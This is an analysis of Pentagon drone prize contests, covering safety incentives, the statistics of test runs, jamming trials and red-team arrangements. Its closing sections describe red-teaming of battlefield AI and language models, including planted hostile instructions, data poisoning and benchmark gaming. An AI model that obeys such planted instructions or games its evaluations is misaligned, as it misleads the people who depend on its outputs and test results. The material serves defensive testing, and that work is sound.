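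The approval requirement and the subsidy support each other. Small firms might have stayed out without the subsidy, and a firm that accepted the free review might have ignored its findings if approval had not been required.

Winning the prize is weak evidence that a munition is safe. The judges had about a week to assess the entries, and they considered each firm's approach to safety alongside its design and its ability to work with several drones. Under the rules, they were to concentrate on the slides and could choose whether to read the supporting documents, which included the safety assessment. A fuller safety review came later, and the government did not promise that anyone would pass. It estimated that the review would take 45 days, so a firm that submitted its payloads on the last permitted day, 22 June, could expect an answer around 6 August, leaving little time to correct a fault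 before the final.

The Phase II rules included no similar help with testing target recognition or a drone's response to a lost link. Providing it for all 23 models at Fort Carson, at $500,000 each, would have cost $11.5 million, about 3% of the value of the orders on offer.

### The Orchestrator prize

DIU launched its Orchestrator prize on 13 January with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new organisation under US Special Operations Command (DIU, 2026). The prize offered up to $100 million, 10,000 times as much cash as a single Lethality Prize, for software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a whole fleet of uncrewed vehicles. At present, each drone usually needs at least one trained operator.

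Companies had until 25 January to apply and could not join later. The contest was a series of increasingly difficult sprints, and any company that failed one had to leave. Emil Michael, then DIU's acting director, said of companies that could not deliver, "we will move on." Companies that performed well would move straight into follow-on contracts.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes the detailed guidance to companies, which had to be ready to start testing within ten days of learning that DIU had selected them. The later stages would follow over six months. In one example, the commander tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries unless a threat crosses a named line. If the software missed the word "unless", the vehicles would stay idle while the enemy went past, and if it misheard the name of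 the line, it might send them forward too soon.

Ten days is too short to produce much safety evidence, so companies would have entered the first sprint with whatever they already had. A company that failed a sprint was eliminated and lost all the money it might have won later, which made every sprint like the contest for fifth place in Drone Dominance. Engineers will then work on little beyond what the next sprint measures, so the choice of tests matters even more than in a contest where firms can recover from a bad round.

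The guidance required the software to give operators a realistic picture of communications and of what the vehicles were doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Autonomous Warfare Group, likewise said that the human, "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why. Judges could test that understanding by secretly cutting the link to two boats out of five, then asking the operator which ones would still obey an order to stop. Engineers would have much more reason to take the problem seriously if a wrong answer could eliminate their company than if the judges only timed how quickly the boats got into formation.

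DIU's launch statement mentions lethality but not selecting or attacking targets. However, The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes five phases, with target acquisition and engagement in the later ones. DroneDJ (2026) quotes the phrases "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination" for the later stages. "Termination" could mean a strike or just the end of a mission. The difference matters to testers because a misinterpreted order to attack a truck may kill the wrong people, while a misinterpreted order to change formation wastes time.

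Most of what is public about the competitors comes from unnamed sources:

- **SpaceX and xAI** entered, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Singh, writing for Reuters, said the agency could not verify the report.
- **Google** was among the successful applicants but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, as Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported.
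- **Anthropic** submitted a proposal while negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its technology, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026).
- **OpenAI** took part through a partner, Applied Intuition. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, says it limited its contribution to functions such as voice control and excluded target selection.

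Several defence officials also told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands, not control the drones' behaviour. That is a sensible limit, but testers would still have to check the whole system. If the translation software transcribes a grid reference incorrectly, another company's software may send the drones to the wrong place even though it is working correctly.

On the original timetable, the last sprint would have ended around August 2026. DIU expected to make several awards, but neither its launch statement nor these press reports, the latest from April, names a winner or gives a test result. Without that information, the prize offers evidence of how DIU arranges incentives, but little about the software those incentives produced.

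*DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels* (Smith, 2026) describes another DIU contest run in sprints, this time for uncrewed boats that carry at least two attack drones. DIU asked for first-sprint entries by 10 August, planned trials on the water in the autumn, and aimed to get boats into operational use in 120 days. It set aside another $200 million, twice the value of the prize, for follow-on prototypes or production. A safety requirement attached to the follow-on money could therefore influence firms more than one attached to the prize.

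### Payment by stages

A sponsor can also use stages to build up safety evidence. DIU's *Robotic Operation for Autonomous Delivery and Sustainment (ROADS)* is a $30 million prize for driverless cars and vans on military bases. Proposals should explain how the vehicle avoids collisions, what it does when something fails and how often a human has to intervene. Companies that complete a live demonstration can receive up to $500,000. Some then receive up to $10 million each to run a pilot on a base for three or four months or longer, giving the vehicles more autonomy "as the safety case matures". A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

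Under this arrangement, a company is paid more and its vehicles are given more freedom as the evidence accumulates. Driverless cars are easier to assess than armed drones, though, because they have established safety standards and can drive thousands of miles in ordinary conditions.

Companies can still reduce their interventions per mile without making their vehicles safer, by choosing easy roads or telling safety drivers to wait longer before they take over. To prevent this, DIU would need to set the routes and the rules for intervening.

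Milestone grants usually put less pressure on firms because a firm that has won one doesn't have to beat a rival to get the next instalment. iDEX spreads its grants over six milestones, including certification and user trials. If it divided its largest ordinary grant equally, the firm would get ₹2.5 million (about $28,000) for each milestone, so certification would pay as much as a laboratory prototype. However, a firm gains nothing from exceeding the standard.

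Some American schemes combine stages with competition. The National Security Innovation Network (NSIN, 2025) describes Project G.I., a challenge that offers up to $50,000 to each company chosen for a live demonstration and up to $500,000 to each one chosen for the next phase. Users' feedback helps decide who advances, so firms have a good reason to listen to soldiers, but soldiers may not notice a rare fault during a short demonstration.

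### Adding safety to the reward

A firm that spends three weeks on safety while its rivals improve their scores falls behind. An entry gate for safety largely removes this disadvantage because every firm has to spend those weeks. Even the firm fighting for fifth place, which ignored $15,000 a week, would comply because it could not win an order otherwise. But firms will tend to stop once they meet the requirement, so if the gate is 50 successful aborts, few will pay to demonstrate more.

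Scoring would suit wrong-target strikes because it gives firms a reason to keep reducing them. The safety marks would have to be large enough that, in the model, a week spent on safety improved a firm's chance of a higher place by about as much as the week of mission work it replaced. The organisers would also have to publish the weight of these marks before firms planned their work. They should score the drone's behaviour on the range, because marks for safety documents would mostly encourage firms to write better documents.

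The sponsor can also buy safety evidence as a separate item in the contract. This gives it data on every finalist, including those that finish sixth or seventh and may return with a similar drone. It should pay the same amount whatever the results, since a firm that earns more for a clean report has a reason to stop looking for faults. Holmström and Milgrom's argument for splitting tasks supports going further and paying an independent tester who has no stake in the ranking. The firm would still have to support the tests, but this would take much less time than running them itself.

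Deductions are most useful during production, when the ranking can no longer influence the winners. Officials could take drones at random from each batch, order them to abort, and reduce the payment if too many failed. The deduction would have to allow for faults they miss. If they caught the abort fault half the time, the deduction would have to exceed $10.3 million to outweigh the $5.16 million the firm would lose by delivering the second half late. That is 40% of the value of those drones and their munitions.

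A deduction this large would give firms a strong reason to hide faults, so the contract should waive it for any fault that a firm reports before delivery, and extend the deadline while the firm repairs it. The firm with the faulty abort command could then report the fault in the fourth month without losing $5.16 million, although the troops would wait another six weeks for their drones.

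## Deciding how many test runs are enough

If a drone must obey an abort order to qualify for entry, an official still has to decide how many times it must do so. The number depends on how rare a failure has to be and how sure the buyer wants to be that it is that rare. Operators in the Drone Dominance contests flew enough sorties to separate strong drones from weak ones, but far too few to rule out a rare failure in any of them.

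### What the two Gauntlets flew

In the first Gauntlet, 25 teams flew roughly 800 sorties over four mission profiles in two weeks, according to Autonomy Global. That averages 32 sorties per team, or eight per team on each mission. The second Gauntlet's 1,858 sorties average about 81 for each of the 23 models. These figures assume an even split because the organisers have not published the actual counts per team or model. The split can't have been quite even in the first contest, because only some of the teams flew the live-fire mission.

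Harper quotes results showing that 24% of drones reached 10 km in the first Gauntlet and all 11 long-range models reached 15 km in the second. These results don't show how often each model succeeded. The 24% is exactly six out of 25, so the organisers were probably counting models, not flights. If so, a model that reached the distance once may count the same as one that reached it every time.

The improvement is too large to be luck, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The qualifier's 10 km requirement had removed the weakest models before the second final. The first contest sent every kind of drone on the long run, under Georgia pines that weakened radio signals. The published figures don't show how much of the gain came from better drones.

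### What a clean record proves

Suppose a drone obeys every abort order in *n* trials. If its true chance of ignoring an order is *p*, and the trials are independent (the result of one tells you nothing about the next), the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester looks for the value of *p* that would leave only a 5% chance of such a record. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives:

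*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

When all *n* test runs succeed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is at least 30. If the true rate were above this limit, *n* runs without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

| Clean runs | What the number represents | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | One team on one mission, first Gauntlet | 31% |
| 32 | One team on all missions, first Gauntlet | 9% |
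| 81 | One model, second Gauntlet | 3.6% |
| 299 | Runs needed to exclude a 1-in-100 failure | 1% |
| 2,995 | Runs needed to exclude a 1-in-1,000 failure | 0.1% |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, puts the lower limit on the success rate after 20 successes in 20 trials at 83.2%, while the formula above gives 86.1%. The survey's figure is lower because it splits the 5% between a lower and an upper limit. A buyer who is only worried about the drone being worse than it looks can use the one-sided formula above.

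The Gauntlet rows are best cases because they assume that every sortie tested the function in question and that none failed. The Phase II rules did not require any abort orders, so there may have been no runs that tested whether the system obeys them.

Even the best case leaves open a failure rate of 3.6%, at which about 290 drones in an order of 8,000 would fail to abort. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs with a single model, more than all the models flew in both Gauntlets together. At the first Gauntlet's pace of 400 sorties a week, testing that one model would occupy the range for seven and a half weeks.

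One failure in 81 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3.6% to 5.7%, and a tester who sees one failure on the way to 3,000 runs needs about 4,700 in total to reach the same conclusion. Few functions justify this much testing. A commander might accept one drone in 20 getting lost and save the long trials for failures that could kill friendly troops or civilians. Checking that one-in-20 limit would take only 59 runs without a failure.

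### Telling two drones apart

Ranking needs less evidence than this, but more than a contest usually provides. Suppose one drone's true hit rate is 80% and a rival's is 70%. After 32 runs each, the first Gauntlet's average, a judge would put the wrong drone ahead about 18% of the time, counting a tie as half an error. After 81 runs each, the second Gauntlet's average, the error rate would fall to about 7%.

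Robotics researchers face the same problem when they compare two control programs. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each program, assuming a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Under the same assumptions, telling 70% from 80% takes about 290. At 290 trials each, 23 drones would need about 6,700 sorties, more than three and a half times the number at Fort Carson.

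Researchers often use far fewer runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of work on robot hands, discusses an example in which each program gets 20 trials and one scores 18 points higher than the other. There is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the higher-scoring program is really the worse one.

Close scores matter most near the cut-off for orders. In the first Gauntlet, the firm in eleventh place received an order for 1,500 drones, while the firm in twelfth received nothing. Inside Unmanned Systems reported that the firms in sixth to eleventh place all scored between 70 and 72.9 points. If the scores were hit percentages, one extra hit in 32 sorties would add 3.1 points, enough to move the eleventh-placed firm up to sixth. The comparison is rough because the real scores also included operators' opinions and factory assessments. Luck is less likely to explain the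 lead of almost 12 points held by Skycutter, the London firm that came first.

The winner's score also tends to overstate its quality. If 11 identical drones each hit 75% of the time and fly 81 sorties each, the luckiest will win, and its score will average about 82% even though it is no better than the rest. With 25 identical drones and 32 sorties each, the winning score averages 89%. Real drones differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than most of its rivals, but part of its lead is still luck. The simplest correction is to fly the winner again after the contest and estimate its hit rate only from the new flights.

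### Where the arithmetic breaks down

All these calculations assume independent runs. *Physical AI* notes that shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation can make trials resemble one another. In the first Gauntlet, each team used up only ten drones over about 32 sorties, so some aircraft must have flown several times, and one bad motor could have spoiled more than one sortie. For the second, S2MARTS required only six sets of ground equipment from each firm, so a faulty control station could have affected a sixth of a firm's flights.

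The standard statistical correction for this divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of sorties each crew flies and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a crew. If nine crews fly nine sorties each and *ρ* is 0.2, the divisor is 2.6, so the 81 sorties provide about as much information as 31 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then goes back up to about 9%, roughly where it was with the first Gauntlet's average.

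Software changes further reduce the number of flights that count. If a firm updates its recognition model after the 60th of 81 sorties, only the last 21 test the version that troops will receive. Even if all 21 succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate is 13%. Firms could also change their drones between the June qualifier and the final, so testers can't simply add the qualifying flights to the total.

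The drones in the order may also differ from those in the test. Each finalist built 120 drones for the second Gauntlet, and the two first-place winners then had to build 8,000. During months of production, a firm may hire new assemblers or change camera suppliers, and test flights in the summer can't reveal a bad batch of cameras that arrives in December. If inspectors pick 59 drones at random from a batch and all of them pass, they can exclude a fault rate above 5% in that batch with 95% confidence, but only for faults the inspection can detect.

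Untested conditions are the hardest to correct for, because more flights in the conditions already tested don't help. Suppose a tenth of wartime missions take place in snow, and a drone completes 81 sorties without a failure, none of them in snow. Its failure rate in snow could be anything up to 100%, so its overall failure rate could be as high as 13%, instead of 3.6%. Even for the first Gauntlet, it isn't clear whether the operators flew at night. Autonomy Global describes night missions in the urban area, while Inside Unmanned Systems says the contest did not test night operations.

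### Choosing better flights

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions or even trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and teammates. It advises testers to spread their runs over many conditions, because repeating runs under one condition shows only how much results vary under that condition. Its main tool is the designed experiment, in which testers choose the combination of conditions for each run in advance to learn as much as possible from a small number of runs.

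The long-range mission shows how many flights this can save. It has 96 combinations of target, movement, light and weather, or 192 if each is tested with and without jamming. Yet 16 carefully chosen flights can cover every pair of settings at least once, such as a moving target at night or heavy armour in rain. With 81 sorties, testers could fly all 16 five times.

Such a plan can still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions combine, such as a moving truck at dusk in rain. It covers only the conditions its designers listed, and it gives a poor estimate of the success rate in any one of them. *RoboLab* (2026), which tests robot control programs in simulation, reports that ten trials estimate a success rate near 50% only to within about 30 percentage points either way. A hundred trials narrow that to about 10. Pooling the results from all conditions gives a much more precise average,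 but a drone with a good average may still perform very badly at night.

Testers can also compare rivals with fewer runs by testing them in matched pairs. If two drones attack the same target in the same hour with the same crew, weather and skill affect both about equally. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 such pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference. Matching needs careful scheduling, and crews have to alternate which drone they fly first because they learn from the first attack.

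An organiser can also use the results so far to decide when to stop testing. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents a method that stops early when one program is clearly ahead and continues when the two are close. *Physical AI* reports that a test of this kind, using 10 to 50 trials, cut the number needed by up to 32%. An organiser can't get the same saving by watching the leaderboard and stopping when the leader looks safe, because the ordinary formulas assume a number of runs fixed beforehand, and each extra check gives a drone another chance to be ahead by luck.

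Graded scores reduce the number of test runs needed even further. A drone that misses by one metre and one that misses by 50 both score zero on a pass-or-fail test, but the distances are good evidence of which has the better guidance. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines graded scores with early stopping and tests the method on simulated and real robots. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that this combination reduced the number of runs by about 45%, and that in one case 18 graded trials established a difference that would have needed 80 pass-or-fail trials.

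These methods suit a fly-off well and would let organisers use more flights to settle the close contest for fifth place. They help much less with rare failures. A tester who wants to rule out a 1-in-1,000 failure rate still needs about 3,000 clean runs, because only a failure would allow testing to stop early. Graded scores also help little when the failure is of a different kind, since a drone that locks on to an ambulance may still hit it dead centre.

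The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, told its staff in *Best Practices and Statistical Measures of Merit for Assessing Test Designs* (2013) that confidence and power would remain the main tools for judging whether a test was large enough. Confidence is the chance of avoiding a false alarm, and power is the chance of detecting a real difference. A challenge organiser could publish both before the first flight without revealing the scenarios.

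### Simulation checked against flights

A simulator can run far more trials than a test range. The Department of Defense guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and put a system through trillions of scenarios. It recommends running the drone's actual software inside the simulator, on government-owned equipment, so that the developer's goals don't bias the results. The government needs access to the software to do this, so a programme manager has to secure that access in the contract.

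Ten thousand simulated aborts without a failure give an upper limit of 0.03% on the simulated drone's failure rate. Whether that limit also applies to the real drone depends on how well the simulator reproduces mud on the lens, a weak battery and a radio signal that fades in and out. DOT&E therefore says that testers must couple digital models with live data. Under the guidebook's approach, they would compare the spread of the results as well as the average.

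This check works best for common events. If the simulator predicts a 75% hit rate and the drone hits 60 times in 80 flights, the flights support the prediction. If the simulator predicts one ignored abort in 1,000, 80 flights without a failure can't confirm that rate, because the result would also be unsurprising if the true rate were one in 200. Simulation is more useful for finding the conditions in which a drone is likely to fail, so that testers can focus their live flights on those conditions. The guidebook suggests starting with large batches of cheap tests on single components, such as the target detector and its camera, and then skipping conditions in which the system is already known to fail or to succeed easily.

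### Repeated contests

A second contest adds new flights, different weather and new operators, and shows which of the earlier winners were partly lucky. DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026) lists the 11 firms that won orders in the first Gauntlet. Of these, only Neros, Skycutter and ModalAI made the top five in either category of the second. Swarm Defense Technologies, XTEND Reality and Vector won no orders in March but made the top five in September. Skycutter, which had led the first contest by a wide margin, came fourth at long range and missed the top five in close quarters.

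Factors other than chance also contributed to this. The second contest was harder and gave operators more training, and Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials* said beforehand that these changes could favour more sophisticated drones. Firms had also improved their products, and new rivals had entered. Because the drones, missions and operators all changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed to a firm's rise or fall.

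Organisers could separate these effects by flying one unchanged drone from the previous round as a reference and repeating one old mission alongside the new ones. This would take perhaps 80 extra sorties. If the reference drone scored 15 points lower than before, the missions had become harder. Firms would know the old mission and could train for it, so its results shouldn't count towards their ranking.

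### Retesting updates and learning from use

After delivery, the number of flights is no longer the main constraint. Under the rules in S2MARTS's request, an order for 8,000 drones includes at least 1,200 reusable training payloads. If units flew each one three times and gave an abort order on every flight, they would have 3,600 runs, enough to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher if none failed. Troops need to practise with the drones anyway, so the extra work would be recording each flight, the software version and the result in the same way at every base.

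Combat flights give more realistic evidence than test flights but a less complete record. A one-way attack drone destroys itself and any data it carries, and jamming may cut its video before the flight ends. Reports will be missing most often for the flights that went wrong. If an alert operator steers away from a bad lock, the error will not be counted unless someone records the near miss.

The Department of Defense manual on AI testing requires a plan for monitoring a system after fielding, with criteria that trigger new tests. Triggers can include a model update or a drift in performance as the surroundings change. The manual also calls for automated regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that an update has not broken anything. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developer never sees. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning,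 in which software learns by trial and error.

A sensible first step in testing a target recognition update is to run the new model on video from earlier flights, which takes hours and can cover thousands of targets. This can't show how the drone would fly, because if the new model had recognised the truck sooner, the drone would have turned sooner and its camera would have recorded different images from then on. A short set of live flights has to follow, and 59 without a failure would exclude a new fault that occurs more than 5% of the time. At one update every 45 days, that comes to about 480 flights a year for each model, which is manageable if the Pentagon keeps a range and a crew for the purpose.

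## Arranging jamming, cyber attack and red-teaming

Ordinary test flights reveal faults that turn up by chance, but an enemy looks for faults and triggers them repeatedly. A drone that gets lost on only one flight in 50 may get lost on every flight once an opponent works out what went wrong. More flights on a quiet range won't reveal this weakness, so someone has to attack the drone during testing.

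The organiser has to name the enemy and the harms that matter, choose the attackers, give them access and time, decide how their findings will affect the result, and retest any repaired systems. The people and equipment needed depend on the kind of attack.

| Test | What the attackers do | What the organiser learns |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic warfare | Jam or imitate radio and satellite signals | Whether the drone can still navigate, obey its operator and reach the target |
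| Cyber security | Look for a way into the drone, its ground station or its software updates | Whether an outsider could read its data, alter its software or take control |
| Deception of sensors or target recognition | Hide, disguise or imitate targets | Whether the software misses real targets or chooses false ones |
| Red-teaming of a language model | Give the model hostile or misleading instructions, or plant them in material it reads | Whether it leaks information, gives dangerous advice or passes on a wrong order |

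A good result in one test is little evidence of how a drone will do in the others. A drone with a well-encrypted radio may be hard to hijack but still chase a decoy. The winner of the first Drone Dominance contest used a fibre-optic cable, according to Inside Unmanned Systems. Such a drone may have no radio control link to jam while the cable holds, so attackers would learn more by targeting its camera, navigation or software.

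### Naming the enemy and the harms

S2MARTS listed resilience to jamming and to the loss of satellite navigation among the objectives for the second Drone Dominance contest, but gave no power, frequency or distance for the jammer. DIU was similarly broad in *Project G.I* (2025), telling firms to expect a "fully-contested electromagnetic spectrum" in the first mission. Organisers have good reason to keep exact threats out of a public document, but the test team still needs a private description that another team could reproduce, such as a vehicle-mounted jammer three kilometres from the target, with a trained crew. Without that description, nobody can tell whether this year's jammed flights were harder than last year's.

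Jamming may make a drone land in a field, which loses the force one drone, or leave it searching for a target by itself with no operator able to stop it, which could kill people. A judge who records both outcomes only as a miss omits this difference, which is more important than the miss itself. The record should show where the drone went after the attack began and whether its warhead was armed.

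### DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines

DIU has a set of questions that can help with this planning. It published its Responsible AI Guidelines in November 2021, after more than a year of trying to apply the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI to real prototypes. They take the form of worksheets for companies, military customers and DIU's programme managers, with one set for each phase of a project:

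- **Planning.** The team defines the task, the measures of success and a baseline for comparison. It works out who could be harmed, how badly and how likely that is. It also decides how to find errors and roll the system back if it goes wrong.
- **Development.** The team plans how to prevent deliberate or accidental manipulation of the data and the model's output. It decides who will monitor performance and who may change the system, and sets out roles for outside auditors.
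- **Deployment.** The team keeps checking that the task and data still match the original plan, that the system still works and that no new harms have appeared.

Eleven companies tried the guidelines in 2022, according to DIU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*. DIU estimated that each worksheet would take two to six hours, so completing one at each of the three stages would take 6 to 18 hours. That is enough time to name the harms and plan a test, but not to attack the system. DIU acknowledged this limit and counted the process as successful if the team had "surfaced and documented" the problems, even if nobody had solved them.

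One company did not want to explain how it checked for unintended bias, because the answer might reveal how its algorithm worked. DIU promised confidentiality and asked for a description of the company's metrics instead of its source code, which satisfied the company. This compromise was sensible for a discussion about planning, but a red team would need more than a description, because the company's metrics cover only the problems the company thought to measure.

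The last phase was the weakest. The military often lacked the staff or tools to monitor a product after delivery, so it relied on companies to monitor themselves, and customers rarely set aside money for this. DIU knew of no one in the defence establishment who had audited an AI system already in use.

The status of the guidelines in 2026 is uncertain. They were never law, although a contract could bind a company to them. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy ordering its Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new policy. The strategy's passage on "Responsible AI" covers ideological tuning of models and suppliers' limits on lawful military use. It does not mention DIU's guidelines, and nothing in it conflicts directly with planning for harm, manipulation or rollback. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s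 new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy does not mention meaningful human control either, although it does not explicitly abandon it.

But the strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and it creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. DIU's current solicitation does not require the guidelines either, so they are now probably only advice unless a particular agreement includes them. A programme manager who wants the worksheets completed should put them into the statement of work and pay for the time this takes, as DIU recommended in 2022.

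### Getting permission to jam

Jamming satellite navigation during a test can cause interference that reaches airliners and nearby towns. Organisers in the United States therefore have to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Federal Communications Commission and the Pentagon's spectrum managers, according to C4ISRNET, a defence technology publication. Outside a military base, they also need an FAA waiver to fly a drone beyond the operator's sight. Many ranges have no equipment for electronic warfare tests, and the best-equipped ones, such as White Sands in New Mexico, are busy with larger programmes.

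DIU's *Project Spectrum Strike* puts the time needed for spectrum authorisation at 75 to 180 days. Drone Dominance firms had to send their spectrum paperwork by 8 May, only 31 days before the qualifier was due to start. With so little time, organisers must either use radios and jamming that officials can approve unusually quickly or apply for permission before they know who will enter.

DIU's search for a site took about a year. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of its autonomy projects, began looking in the summer of 2024. His first choice was Ukraine, where drones face real jamming every day, but political approval became unlikely, and other countries had restrictions similar to American ones. He settled on a range near Fort Wainwright in Alaska. Few people live nearby, and in late June there are almost 21 hours of daylight for flying.

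The jammers belonged to the Army's 11th Airborne Division, and many were more than 20 years old, built for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They were poorly suited to disrupting the drones' control links, so on the second day the division concentrated on jamming satellite navigation, with more success. C4ISRNET cites an earlier National Academies report, from 2021, which found that most such tests used old threat systems rather than modern ones that can change frequency through software.

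The drones still did badly. Five companies brought aircraft or radios, and most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. Two of the aircraft were long-range attack drones from Artemis, a DIU project with about $16 million from Congress. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) describes how one, made by AV, repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. The other, made by Dragoon, flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. Both got closer to their targets by the end of the four days.

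Emeneker did not want to blame the jamming before he had studied the data, because software bugs might also have contributed. The companies' baseline flights on the first day help to separate the two causes, but it would be better to fly each mission twice, with and without jamming, using the same drone and software version. If the drone misses both times, its maker has an ordinary fault to repair. Because the jammers were so old, the Alaska results probably made the drones look more resilient than they would be against a modern army.

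In the summer of 2025 DIU also set up a Range Strike Group to map the rules, suggest where to simplify them and look for new test sites. Will Ryan, one of its leaders, questioned whether a remote Alaskan range needed the same restrictions as a site near New York City. In May 2026 Inside Unmanned Systems reported that Drone Dominance officials were working on faster permissions but could not promise them soon.

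The following month DIU opened Spectrum Strike, a $2 million prize for software to speed up the approvals. The winning software would send each request to the right agencies, model the likely interference and aim to get a decision in less than five days. Units could request routine activities with a single click from a library of those already approved. DIU also wanted the software never to miss a serious risk to aircraft or satellite navigation, though no finite number of tests can prove that it never would. With quicker approvals, contest organisers could change the jamming between rounds to surprise the entrants, although the organisers would still need newer jammers.

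S2MARTS's plans for the third phase of Drone Dominance included a semi-permanent government test site, possibly with satellite jamming and other counter-drone equipment, where firms could adapt their drones within weeks. Access to the site would help small firms more than almost any cash prize, because they can't easily get permission to jam signals themselves. But firms would also learn to beat the jammers at that site, so the organisers should save at least one kind of interference for the final.

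### Choosing the attackers

The published rules for the second Drone Dominance contest did not require an independent red team. Firms could expect jamming in the scenarios, but the rules neither specified who would carry it out nor required a cyber test of the drone. The organisers planned a counter-drone red team for the Fort Carson contest, but they could have shrunk or cancelled it without breaking a published rule. For the third phase, NSTXL lists separate documents on software safety and safety data, but none with a title about cyber security or red-teaming.

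The second-phase rules required firms to assess themselves under the Pentagon's cyber security certification scheme, at level one to enter and level two to receive an order, but the scheme covers only the firms' own networks. India has a similar gap, since its armed services may send software for a specialist security check only when they already have a concern.

An independent attacker should not answer to a manager whose schedule depends on the test finding no problems, or have any business with the entrants. Drone Dominance's two outside advisory firms agreed by contract not to make related products and to keep the entrants' information confidential. A red-team contractor could agree to the same terms.

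The attackers' access also depends on the contract. Under the second-phase rules, the government could show a firm's technical data to a support contractor, but needed the firm's permission for most other disclosures. A red team hired as a support contractor could therefore study the designs. The clause does not mention training data or a copy of the trained model, so an organiser who wants attackers to have these should ask for them explicitly.

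### DARPA's tests of battlefield AI

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to find out how much damage attackers can do to AI in the field. Its *SABER Proposer Day Presentation* (2025), used that March to invite companies to join the SABER programme, described the security risks of battlefield AI as "unknown". Researchers have fooled many recognition models in laboratories, but a trick that works on a still photograph may fail against a moving vehicle with several sensors, in dust and changing light.

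DARPA says the programme will hold a series of exercises in which a red team attacks existing autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The red team must show how an attack affects a military operation, and the exercises also show which defences work. These findings are closer to what a commander needs than the percentage of images a system misreads. If attackers fool the camera but the vehicle still reaches its destination, the weakness may not matter much.

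DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the ground vehicles carry colour cameras and laser scanners, that the aircraft carry colour and thermal cameras, and that the red team has to consider effects on more than one sensor. A company with expertise only in cyber attack may join, because DARPA will combine the company's team with specialists in other methods, such as physical objects that confuse a camera.

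DARPA will give the attackers different amounts of information about the systems and compare the results, which is the most useful part of the design. An enemy might know only what a drone looks like in flight, might have captured one, or might have stolen its software. If an attack works only with a stolen copy of the model, the buyer should spend money on guarding the model. If it works for anyone who has watched the drone fly, the buyer needs to repair or replace the drone.

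SABER has not yet produced a finished method that challenge organisers can copy. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported that DARPA had awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract for its part of the work. That is about 1.3% of the minimum budget for the second phase of Drone Dominance. A contest with orders on that scale could afford a serious red team, even if the full cost were several times BAE's share.

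### Red-teaming language models

An attacker can try hundreds of instructions on a language model in a day, because the work doesn't require a range, a jammer or good weather. Thinking of the right instructions is harder, and depends on knowing the job the model will be used for. A security specialist may get a model to reveal a password, but a nurse is more likely to notice that it has suggested a dangerous dose.

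In January 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced that more than 200 clinicians and health-care analysts had tested three language models in its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming pilot. They tested the models for two possible uses in military medicine, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, and reported more than 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The exercise was useful for finding faults to fix, but the total doesn't measure how often the models fail, because participants were looking for faults and several may have reported the same one.

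A crowd is hard to reassemble every time a supplier changes its model. In March 2026 DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a shared testing system under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* describes two parts. One is an evaluation harness, which is software that gives any supplier's AI the same tasks under the same conditions and scores the answers. The other is a set of benchmarks, which are standard tasks based on government work at every level of secrecy. The benchmarks have to resist gaming, in which a supplier trains its model to do well on the test without making it better at the job.

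Officials wanted the harness to red-team each model automatically by sending it hostile instructions and known attack patterns. They also wanted it to simulate a poor or broken network. An automated system can try every old attack on a new model overnight, but it is less likely to find an attack nobody has used before, so it can supplement a human team but not replace one.

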